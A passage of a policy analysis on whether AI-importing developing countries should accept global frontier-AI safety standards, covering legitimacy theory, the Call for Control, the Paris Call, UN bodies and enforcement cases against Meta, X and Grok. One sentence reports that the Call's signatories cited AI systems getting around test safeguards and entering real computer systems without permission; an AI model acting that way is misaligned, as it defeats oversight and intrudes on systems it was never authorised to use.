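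The data center argument has weakened for most of these countries, since most new AI compute now goes to the United States. The argument about open-weight models still holds, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can modify these models. The paper also raises the question of what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They might then resist safety rules, as some resisted climate rules they thought would slow growth. Nigeria's speech at the UN suggests this was a fair question.

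Much of this case comes from a small group of researchers. Cecil Abungu led or co-wrote both papers and worked on the comparison between AI testing and the malaria campaign. Sumaya Nur Adan co-wrote the 2023 paper and the Brookings article. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

The main reply is that a ministry with few specialists should use them on harms that are already happening. If a government's only five AI specialists spent a year testing whether models can help make pathogens, they would add little to the work of developers and larger institutes abroad. If they spent it on a credit-scoring system used by local banks, they might find a problem nobody else was looking for. Working on current harms also benefits people who need help now.

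This reply is convincing about biological tests, which need rare expertise and produce much the same results everywhere, but less convincing about cyberattacks. The same incident response team can deal with ordinary ransomware this year and an AI-assisted attack the next, so the government does not have to choose between present and future harms. Preparing a position for a UN meeting also takes far less work than building a laboratory. Importers can reasonably leave much of the testing to others, but leaving them all the decisions as well would be risky.

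### Did the incidents of 2026 change positions?

Gill said in Global Issues that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Many of the 135 must have led importing countries. This does not show that the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier persuaded them, because much of the increase may have come between ChatGPT's release and 2026. The count could also include leaders who were worried about being left behind.

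A better test is whether the same government changed its position after July. India is the strongest candidate, since it called for an AI law in October. The timing fits, but the IT minister also stressed deepfakes and harm to users, which had been growing for years. The later delay to the consultation paper is easier to connect to frontier AI, since the ministry gave that as the reason.

Other governments moved less. Nigeria and Argentina argued against caution in September, after the break-in became public, and Brazil still had not voted on its bill in November. Pakistan took a strong position on frontier models, but its concern about military AI gave it a separate reason to do so.

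Support for Norway and Finland's call to control frontier models grew from 22 leaders in September to 32 states and the European Commission by November. The incidents and two months of diplomacy may both have helped. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare each government's speeches from 2025 and 2026, counting warnings about dangerous models separately from complaints about access.

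## Who sets global safety standards and whether importers should accept them

Companies and rich governments write most of the standards for frontier AI. An importing government may agree with them that biological weapons are a danger but still object that it was not consulted. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

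Her complaint is about who writes the rules, and it leaves open whether they are good. A country might sensibly follow a good rule that foreigners wrote. Political scientists treat the two questions separately when they study what makes an authority legitimate.

### Three tests of legitimacy

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that decisions reflect what the people subject to them want. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that decisions solve their problems. An authority can have either kind without the other. An unelected central bank that keeps prices stable, for example, may have output legitimacy but not input legitimacy.

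Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on whether the process between the public's demands and the results works well, whether decision-makers answer for what they do, and whether outsiders can see in and take part. Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for a weak public voice, and vice versa. A good process cannot replace either, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit both. For instance, an AI company could prevent a disaster in Ghana without consulting any Ghanaians, but if it had hidden a failed test, Ghanaians would have little reason to trust its next good result.

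Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about the European Union, whose citizens elect a parliament. Because there is no world parliament, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for global bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). For them, a legitimate institution has the right to rule, which means that it is justified in issuing rules and seeking compliance, and that the people it addresses have a reason to comply besides fear of punishment.

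Their standard starts with the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also avoid serious injustices, bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly beat, and follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. Outsiders must be able to get enough reliable information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the goals themselves.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think consent is enough by itself, partly because powerful states can make refusal too harmful for weak ones. But they do not demand full justice either, since a somewhat unfair institution can deserve support if the realistic alternative is worse. An importer therefore has to compare the developers' standards with what it would have without them, which may be no standards for severe model risks.

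### Five sources of standards

The table applies the three tests to the main places where standards for frontier AI come from.

| | Do those affected have a say? | Is the process open and accountable? | Do the results protect people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | No formal role for importing governments | Companies publish them but make the final decisions themselves | Can stop a dangerous release; weak on deployment risks |
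| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, one African and none Latin American | Publishes joint tests; access to models is often voluntary | Finds failures but cannot order repairs |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich countries and the EU wrote the code | Companies report on themselves | Broad list of risks, no penalties |
| Summit series | About 30 signatories in 2023, 89 in 2026 | Public declarations with little follow-up | Led to the frameworks; otherwise mostly voluntary promises |
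| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | General Assembly sets the mandates and approves panel members | Evidence and discussion, no binding rules |

Importing countries have the least say over the AI companies, which have the most power to keep a dangerous model off the market. These countries have equal standing at the UN, but the UN cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

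Much of this split dates from the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies agreed to set their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, but the commitments gave no comparable role to the governments of countries that import the models.

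Importing governments did help with a separate statement at the same summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Chile, India and Indonesia among the 27 countries that signed it with the EU. The signatories agreed that criteria for judging a frontier model's risks could include "deployment contexts", such as the wider system around the model. The companies mostly test the model itself. If their frameworks also covered deployment contexts, a weak power grid might count in a release decision.

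Public accountability is weakest in a pledge that executives of the largest AI companies signed at a White House lunch on September 29, 2026. They called it "morally binding". Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. State laws such as California's SB 53 still apply to these companies, but importing governments have no part in the pledge or the state laws.

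The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Brazil were not founding members. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had also dropped from their names in 2025.

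The G7 finished its code of conduct in 2023 and opened a Friends Group for other countries the following year. Governments that joined the group could support the code, but it was too late for them to help draft it.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. The United States voted against, and another 72 UN members did not vote, so support for the panel is broad but not universal.

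Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, without telling governments which policies to adopt. The mandate covers only civilian AI, so Pakistan would have to raise its worry about nuclear decisions elsewhere.

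The panel summarises research but does not commission it, so its membership can be more balanced than its evidence. A Peruvian expert would have little to cite on how chatbots behave in Quechua if no laboratory had tested them. Danish wants the panel to look at several such gaps, including how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data and whether access to frontier models is becoming more unequal.

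The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the arrangement, first met in Geneva in July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chair it. Governments use it to compare experience and discuss cooperation, so a country can put a problem on the agenda but cannot get a binding decision.

### Countries outside the discussion

In 2024, a UN advisory body on AI checked which countries belonged to seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the OECD's principles. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

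UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave a similar figure in November 2026, when he said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He presumably meant talks devoted to AI, since the General Assembly had adopted resolutions on the subject by consensus in 2024. The small gap between 118 and 111 doesn't measure progress, because the advisory body counted membership of selected initiatives, while Guterres counted newcomers at one meeting.

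More governments are talking about AI. Dunya News reported that Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, said 128 delegations had raised the subject in 2026, up from five in 2022. But a government can give a speech about AI without having seen a draft of any standard.

The number of venues makes this worse. Danish describes forums with overlapping agendas and sometimes contradictory approaches, and argues that developing countries' priorities have often lost out as a result. In 2026 alone, a diplomat following AI would have needed to cover meetings in New Delhi in February, Geneva in July, New York in September, and both Paris and Bridgetown in November. France can send a different specialist to each, while a small foreign ministry might have one person for all technology policy.

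### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on September 21, 2026. The full text is in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission, and they made three demands:

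1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

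The second demand includes something importers have been asking for, and the leaders added that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. They did not mention jobs, discrimination or surveillance. The "mandatory" testing in the Call would bind a company only if a government passed a law requiring it.

At launch, the Call had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the president of the European Commission, according to the President of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Kenya and South Africa signed from Africa, and Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye (which is partly in Europe) signed from Asia. The other countries were Australia, Canada and eleven in Europe. Nobody signed from Latin America or the Caribbean.

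The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, were not on the launch list. Neither were Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Nigeria. Barbados was also absent, although its prime minister wants a kill switch for AI. A government may have been absent because it disagreed or because nobody approached it in time. The list grew to 21 countries and the Commission within a day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and to 32 states and the Commission by November.

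The Call began among Western leaders. When Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about the plan, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney has also proposed a global body for "technology stability" to help set norms. Kenya's William Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Call, which gives it a wider base, though signing a text is a weaker form of influence than starting one.

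Still, those two signatures are evidence that frontier safety is not only a Western concern. Neither Kenya's national strategy nor South Africa's policy framework covers frontier models in any depth, yet both countries' presidents backed an international institution to control them.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies could also sign. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed at launch, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Bahrain was the only state outside Europe and North America, and none of the ten companies came from Africa, Latin America or China.

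The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and stress-test results. For a ministry with no laboratory, this may be the most useful promise in either declaration, if the companies keep it. The signatories also committed to standards that national authorities set or recognise, with credible outside evaluation.

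The French safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call was too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not commit to a shared limit on acceptable risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

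The official versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ. The Élysée's version lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the version from the Prime Minister of Canada leaves it out. This one-word difference may be only an editing slip, but an importer would very much want to know whether outsiders can verify a company's promises.

Two weeks later, Macron said in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He argued that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reported.

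This would give the declaration some of the enforcement power it lacks. It would work best for the EU because its market is so large. If Ghana alone set the same condition, Google might decide that the Ghanaian market was not worth signing for, and Ghana would lose access to Gemini. A group of importing countries would have a better chance than Ghana alone.

The proposal could also work against importers. A start-up in Nairobi that wanted to sell in Europe would have to accept principles that no African government had signed at launch. Buchanan and Keohane's warning about consent applies here, because a company or country that signs to keep its customers was not really free to refuse. France could make the condition fairer by first inviting importing governments to revise the text.

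### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls on AI, while China does not oppose oversight within the UN. Each country has its own venue.

The American one is Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. Nearly three dozen countries have signed its declaration on AI regulatory policy, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, about as many as had joined the Call for Control by November. At a Pax Silica event in June, a US official named Helberg described the danger of AI "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", The National (2026) reported. He said Washington had managed the release of advanced models carefully so that its friends and partners would not come under attack. This may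 well have made those partners safer, but Washington decided which countries were its friends and what counted as a danger to them.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. The organization emphasizes development and sharing technology, which is closer to what many importers ask for. Pakistan is a founding member.

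A more welcome agenda would not by itself make the organisation legitimate. An importer would want to know how members vote, who pays the staff, and whether the organisation could examine the safety tests of a company such as DeepSeek. If China provided the headquarters, much of the money and the models, a small member might hesitate to criticise a Chinese developer. A country that relied on American chips would have the same problem in Pax Silica.

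Competition between the two sides gives importers some bargaining power, because each wants members. It also splits the rules further and adds meetings for ministries that already cannot attend them all.

### The case for developer-led standards

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they have the trained parameters, the training records and the results of failed tests. They also employ or hire the few people who can judge whether a chatbot's advice on a virus would work. A committee of diplomats could set a threshold for biological risk, but it would have to consult many of the same specialists.

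Companies can also act faster. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. The UN took almost as long to appoint the members of its panel. Treaties take even longer. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before adopting it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. A standard for frontier models that took 17 years would cover models that were no longer in use.

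Being able to change safety rules quickly is less of an advantage when a company uses that speed to loosen them. In 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its list of critical risks without needing agreement from other countries, and slow procedures would have made that harder.

The best argument for importers accepting global safety standards is that some of the protection is free. If a safeguard in California stops someone from designing a pathogen, people in Bolivia benefit even though their government had no part in it. By Scharpf's output test, this is a good result. Delaying the safeguard until all 193 UN members agreed on a procedure would leave everyone less safe in the meantime.

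### Which harms count, and who pays

The same argument is much weaker for harms that developers do not look for. Whoever writes a standard chooses which harms it covers, and the Paris Call's common framework focuses on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, also call the biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic. But they give equal prominence to mass surveillance, discrimination, and data centers that drain water in drought-affected areas.

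In their *Joint statement* (2026) to the Geneva Dialogue, two civil society groups in the Global South, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, said that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They asked governments to invest in public computing power and to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle from climate agreements, all states share a duty, but those that did more to cause the problem carry more of it. For AI, it could mean that the United States and China pay for most of the testing while Malawi contributes what it can.

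The climate analogy is limited because rich countries' emissions harm countries that benefited little from them, whereas many countries worried about AI also want more of it. The principle fits best where a country bears a risk from models it hardly uses.

Standards also cost money to meet, and a large company can spread the cost over more customers. Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15%, and that the market became more concentrated as Google's relative share grew. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, so compliance costs may have helped Google only briefly.

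The danger that frontier-model rules pose to small competitors depends on how lawmakers write them. Nigeria's Atlas model is far below the level at which a developer would have to test for biological weapons, so a rule with a capability threshold would not cover it. California's SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A rule that requires a signature for market entry has no such limit, and could weigh as heavily on a ten-person company as on OpenAI.

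### What an extra seat would change

The usual remedy for exclusion is to invite more countries, and it sometimes works. El Salvador trains no frontier models, but as co-chair of the Global Dialogue it helps set the agenda for governments' discussions, which may require only a capable diplomat.

Membership alone gives a country little influence over technical standards. Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, but in the multilingual tests its reviewers had to use categories that others had chosen. To change those categories, Kenya would have needed staff who could propose better ones and show that they worked. Adding ten more countries without such staff would make the membership look fairer without much changing the tests.

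Money for staff would probably do more than money for travel. The staff would also need to be in place before drafting finished, because a specialist who joined afterwards would be in much the same position as a member of the G7's Friends Group.

A harder problem is whom the new seats would represent. Buchanan and Keohane ask for the consent of democratic states because a government that does not answer to its citizens cannot easily consent for them. Several signatories of the Call for Control, including Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. Even if Uganda's government sent an expert to every meeting, that expert would be unlikely to ask for limits on the police cameras that Ugandan activists fear.

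Elected governments have blind spots too, and excluding every autocracy would leave out China and many importers. If China rejected a rule on frontier models, the rule would miss many of the models it was meant to cover. It makes more sense for the standards body to admit all governments and also hear from people outside them, for instance by letting journalists, doctors and rights groups submit evidence that it must answer in public.

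This has its own problems, since nobody elected the rights groups. The organisations that get in may also come from countries that are already well represented. Of the four civil society signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada lists for the Paris Call, LawZero is Canadian, and SaferAI and the research institute Ifri are French. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, also co-chairs the UN panel. There is nothing improper in that, but the same small group of specialists keeps appearing in venues that are supposed to be independent of one another.

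### Accepting some standards and contesting others

Importers can accept some of these standards and reject others. For biological weapons, they have good reason to accept the developers' tests as a minimum, because few importers could run better ones and the alternative is usually no test. Refusing would put little pressure on the companies and would not make people in importing countries safer.

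Importers have much less reason to accept the developers' list of risks as a full definition of safety. Kenya could rely on OpenAI's results for biological risk and still ask for evidence of how a chatbot performs in Kiswahili before its health ministry bought it. It could also support the Call for Control while arguing that the proposed institution should cover surveillance or failures in local languages.

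How much say importers can fairly demand in a standard should depend on how much it affects them. A rule that makes a company in San Francisco test for pathogens places almost no burden on Ghana, so it hardly matters that Ghana did not help write it. A rule that decides which countries may use a model, or when, could leave a Ghanaian bank without the best tool for finding flaws in its own software. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping concerns this second kind of rule, and the governments affected by such rules should help write them.

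## Enforcing AI rules against foreign suppliers

A country that objects to the developers' standards can write its own rules, as Vietnam and Peru have done, but it must then make foreign companies obey them. Enforcement capacity is a state's practical ability to detect a breach, reach the responsible company and make it comply. Dependence on foreign suppliers reduces this capacity, more at some stages of a case than at others.

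Few importing countries have completed an enforcement case against a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from disputes with social media companies. The comparison is reasonable because these companies also serve importing countries from abroad, and Meta builds AI models too. But social media companies earn money from local advertising, so they usually have more to lose in a country than a developer with a few thousand subscribers there.

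### From harm to penalty

A regulator has to notice a harm before it can act. That was easy in January 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to sexualise photographs of women and children. Grok is built into the social media platform X, where anyone could see the results. A biased credit score is much harder to notice, because a trader who is refused a loan cannot see how the software scored other applicants.

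Finding that kind of pattern takes specialists. In September 2025, Brazil's government created 200 specialist posts at its data protection authority, which serves more than 200 million people. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about £66 million a year, over four times what Brazil's AI plan set aside in total for regulation and governance through 2028.

The regulator then needs evidence, much of which is on the supplier's machines abroad. Officials can test a chatbot with their own requests, but only the supplier knows how often the chatbot gave other people harmful answers. Nigeria's consumer and data protection regulators investigated Meta for 38 months before the July 2024 fine, according to JURIST (2024). BusinessDay reported that the consumer regulator also charged Meta $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. That is less than $1,000 a month, so it presumably covered only a small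 part of the cost.

Next, a court may have to decide whether the company is subject to local law. Meta told a Lagos court that it was a Delaware company based in California and that it had not advertised the Lagos office where the plaintiffs claimed to have found it, but the judge ruled against the company (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

Kenyan courts have also rejected Meta's objections to their jurisdiction. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal let content moderators sue Meta over their treatment, although an outsourcing firm had employed them. In April 2025, the High Court agreed to hear a claim that Facebook's algorithm had promoted hate speech during the war in northern Ethiopia. The plaintiffs had filed in December 2022, so establishing jurisdiction alone took more than two years. Kenyan courts might apply the same reasoning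 to a developer that hires data labellers in Nairobi, but one that only sells API access to Kenyans would have a stronger defence.

Dependence on foreign suppliers matters least when a regulator issues an order, since a state needs no foreign help to do that. But the order must comply with the state's own law. In June 2026, a Nigerian court struck down a 60 billion naira penalty against Facebook's local company because the advertising regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026).

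Someone has to check that the company has obeyed the order. The Lagos judge gave Meta eight weeks to file an affidavit, its own sworn statement, showing that its data processing complied with Nigerian law. A regulator that cannot inspect the company's systems has little choice but to rely on that statement.

Collecting a fine is easiest when the company has money in the country. In September 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. A developer that sells subscriptions by credit card may have no local account. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, although they may enforce damages a foreign court awarded to private parties.

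The government also has to withstand retaliation. The company may withdraw its service, and its home government may impose tariffs or restrict access to technology. This threat is more serious for a country whose banks and hospitals run on the supplier's models than for one where people mainly use them for homework.

### A bargaining model

Suppose a regulator demands a change and threatens to block a product if the supplier refuses. The supplier complies if:

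market at stake + expected fine > cost of compliance + cost of the precedent

The value of the market at stake is the profit the supplier would lose if the block went ahead. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of collecting it. The precedent is a disadvantage for the supplier because other countries may demand the same change after one country gets it.

The supplier also has to believe the threat. A threat to block is credible if:

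harm prevented > loss to local users + expected retaliation

The expected damage from retaliation is the damage it would do multiplied by its probability. If the threat of losing market access is not credible, the supplier only has to worry about the fine.

The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. The broad demand requires the supplier to retrain its AI model or lose access for all its products. The narrow demand requires it to switch off one feature in that country or lose access for one product.

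| Invented figures, $ million | Small market, broad demand | Small market, narrow demand | Large market, broad demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by a block | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| Loss to local users | 4 | 1 | 150 |
| Expected retaliation | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Is the threat credible? | No (6 < 9) | Yes (6 > 3) | Yes (300 > 250) |
| Market at stake | 0 (10 if the threat were credible) | 4 | 1,000 |
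| Expected fine | 1 | 1 | 180 |
| Cost of compliance | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of the precedent | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Does the supplier comply? | No (1 < 28) | Yes (5 > 3) | Yes (1,180 > 28) |

The expected fines assume that the small country has a 20% chance of collecting $5 million and the large one a 90% chance of collecting $200 million. Retraining costs the supplier $8 million in either country, which is trivial compared with a billion-dollar market but nearly all the profit from a $10 million one. The small country's broad demand would fail even if the supplier believed the threat, because refusing would still cost the supplier less ($11 million) than complying ($28 million). The small country succeeds when it asks for a cheap change that the supplier can limit to that country.

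The bargaining model is limited because both sides have to guess most of the numbers, and "harm prevented" means harm as the government sees it. An autocrat might value silencing a chatbot that criticises him, and the formula would treat his threat as credible. Choosing the numbers afterwards can also easily make a past case fit, so cases where the size of the demand was clear from the start are better tests.

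### The Grok blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week, according to the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance*. All three governments said they would restore access once the companies complied with local law and strengthened their safeguards.

| | Block began | Block lifted | What the companies promised |
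|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | January 10 | February 1 (announced) | Written steps to improve the service and prevent misuse |
| Malaysia | January 11 | January 23 | Extra preventive and safety measures |
| Philippines | January 16 | January 21 | A version of Grok for the local market that excludes pornographic content |

The Philippine dates come from ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) and the Malaysian end date from Digital Policy Alert (2026). ContentAsia reported on January 26 that Indonesia had also restored access, but an Indonesian official announced the decision only on February 1, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

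Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first formal notice to the companies. Its communications regulator sent notices on January 3 and January 8, SoyaCincau (2026) reported. X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which the regulator found inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design. The block did not apply to the rest of X, according to Bernama (2026), so most Malaysian users lost very little.

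These cases resemble the narrow demand in the table. The governments wanted the companies to disable or restrict one feature, which is far cheaper than retraining a model. The precedent was also limited, because X restricted the feature only where such images are illegal (SWGfL, *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*). The three governments had blocked pornography and gambling sites before, which made their threats more believable.

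X was also under pressure from much larger markets at the time. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, was investigating X and could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from the platform. The European Union opened its own investigation in late January, according to SpaceDaily. X might have restricted the feature even without any block in Southeast Asia. The promise of a separate Philippine version is better evidence of local influence, since a British investigation would not have required one.

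Imposing the blocks was also easier than assessing their effect. A Philippine official said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied, and Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again. Neither government published figures on how often the new safeguards failed. The Lowy Institute adds that bans can push users to circumvent them or switch to less regulated services.

### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

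Nigeria asked for much more than the Southeast Asian governments did. Its data protection regulator wanted Meta to get specific consent before using personal data for behavioural advertising, which is central to Meta's business. Meta resisted, as the bargaining model predicts for a demand that other countries could easily copy.

| Case | Penalty or claim | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer regulator (FCCPC) | $220 million, July 2024 | A tribunal upheld it in April 2025; Meta was negotiating a settlement in September 2026 |
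| Data protection regulator (NDPC) | $32.8 million, February 2025 | The regulator wrote it off in October 2025 |
| Advertising regulator (ARCON) | 60 billion naira ($37.5 million) | A court struck it down in June 2026 |
| Suit by six private applicants | $200 million claimed | The court awarded $100,000 in September 2026; Meta can appeal |

The three regulators' penalties came to $290.3 million. About a quarter of that is no longer outstanding, and the rest depends on settlement talks that Meta entered after losing its first appeal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). This is Nigeria's strongest case, because the tribunal upheld the consumer regulator on nearly all the contested issues, as FCCPC (2025) announced, but more than two years after the fine it was still unclear whether Nigeria had collected the money.

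In court filings, Meta warned that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. The FCCPC called the warning a calculated move to turn the public against its decision. The deadline for payment passed in June 2025, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were still running two months later, according to Techpoint Africa (2025). Meta would have lost a market of over 60 million people by leaving, so its threat was not very credible.

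A company can gain from a threat that it never carries out. Meta challenged the orders of Nigeria's data regulator in court, and the two sides settled before the judge ruled. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) compares the original orders with the final terms. The regulator had told Meta to get its approval before sending Nigerians' data abroad, stop collecting data about people who did not use its services, and assess how its algorithms affected human rights and democracy. Under the settlement, Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve and to follow obligations that were mostly already in Nigerian law. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid the regulator's legal fees.

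The regulator's spokesperson defended the deal as a way to correct Meta's behaviour without harming its business. In June 2026 the regulator launched a programme, with Meta's support, to improve compliance and build expertise, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). A poorly funded regulator could use the help, but it may find it harder to investigate a company that helps pay for its work.

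It is unclear how much the withdrawal warning contributed to the settlement. The data regulator may instead have settled because it feared losing in court, and the advertising regulator's defeat suggests that this fear would have been reasonable. Another weakness is that the damages from the private suit add almost nothing to the expected fine. Six applicants won most of the declarations they wanted, including one that Meta had unlawfully sent personal data abroad, but the court awarded only 0.05% of the money they had claimed.

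### Brazil's disputes with Meta and X

Brazil had more success with a demand that directly concerned AI. On July 2, 2024, its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models. Meta stopped, though it could easily have paid the fine for disobeying, which was only 50,000 reais a day, or about $3 million a year. Two weeks later it also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil. At the end of August the authority let training resume after Meta agreed to tell users clearly about the training, make it easier to object and leave out data from minors.

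The size of the market seems to explain Meta's response better than the size of the fine, since Facebook had about 100 million users in Brazil. Complying also set little new precedent, because Meta had already paused similar training in Europe that June at the request of its Irish regulator. Brazil therefore benefited from the earlier European request. It also had to compromise, and Brazilians went without Meta's AI tools in the meantime.

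The dispute with X went further. The company had refused Supreme Court orders to block accounts that the court accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. On August 17, 2024, it closed its Brazilian office, saying Justice Alexandre de Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. On August 30, after X failed to name a new representative, Moraes ordered internet providers to block the platform. X stayed offline in Brazil until October 8, by which time it had named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines.

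Brazil won, but the case also shows why a regulator may misjudge the risk of retaliation. Donald Trump was not in office when Moraes blocked X, and the American response came more than nine months after the platform returned, too late for Brazil to take it into account.

### Trade pressure

On July 9, 2025, Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media platforms. Six days later, the US trade representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the United States impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unfair to American business, and normally gives the government a year to decide. The investigation covered Brazil's treatment of digital companies and electronic payments, along with ethanol, deforestation, intellectual property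 and corruption.

The pressure covered such a range of subjects that it is impossible to say how much of it was about platforms. But the trade at stake is large compared with any fine. Brazil sold the United States roughly $40 billion of goods in 2024, and losing even 1% of that would cost about 80 times what X paid. The losses also fall on different people, since a coffee grower or a steelworker can lose income because of a ruling about a social network.

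The 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect in August 2025 under an emergency powers law. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that this law does not authorise tariffs. Section 301 is a separate statute, so the ruling did not remove the threat of action under it.

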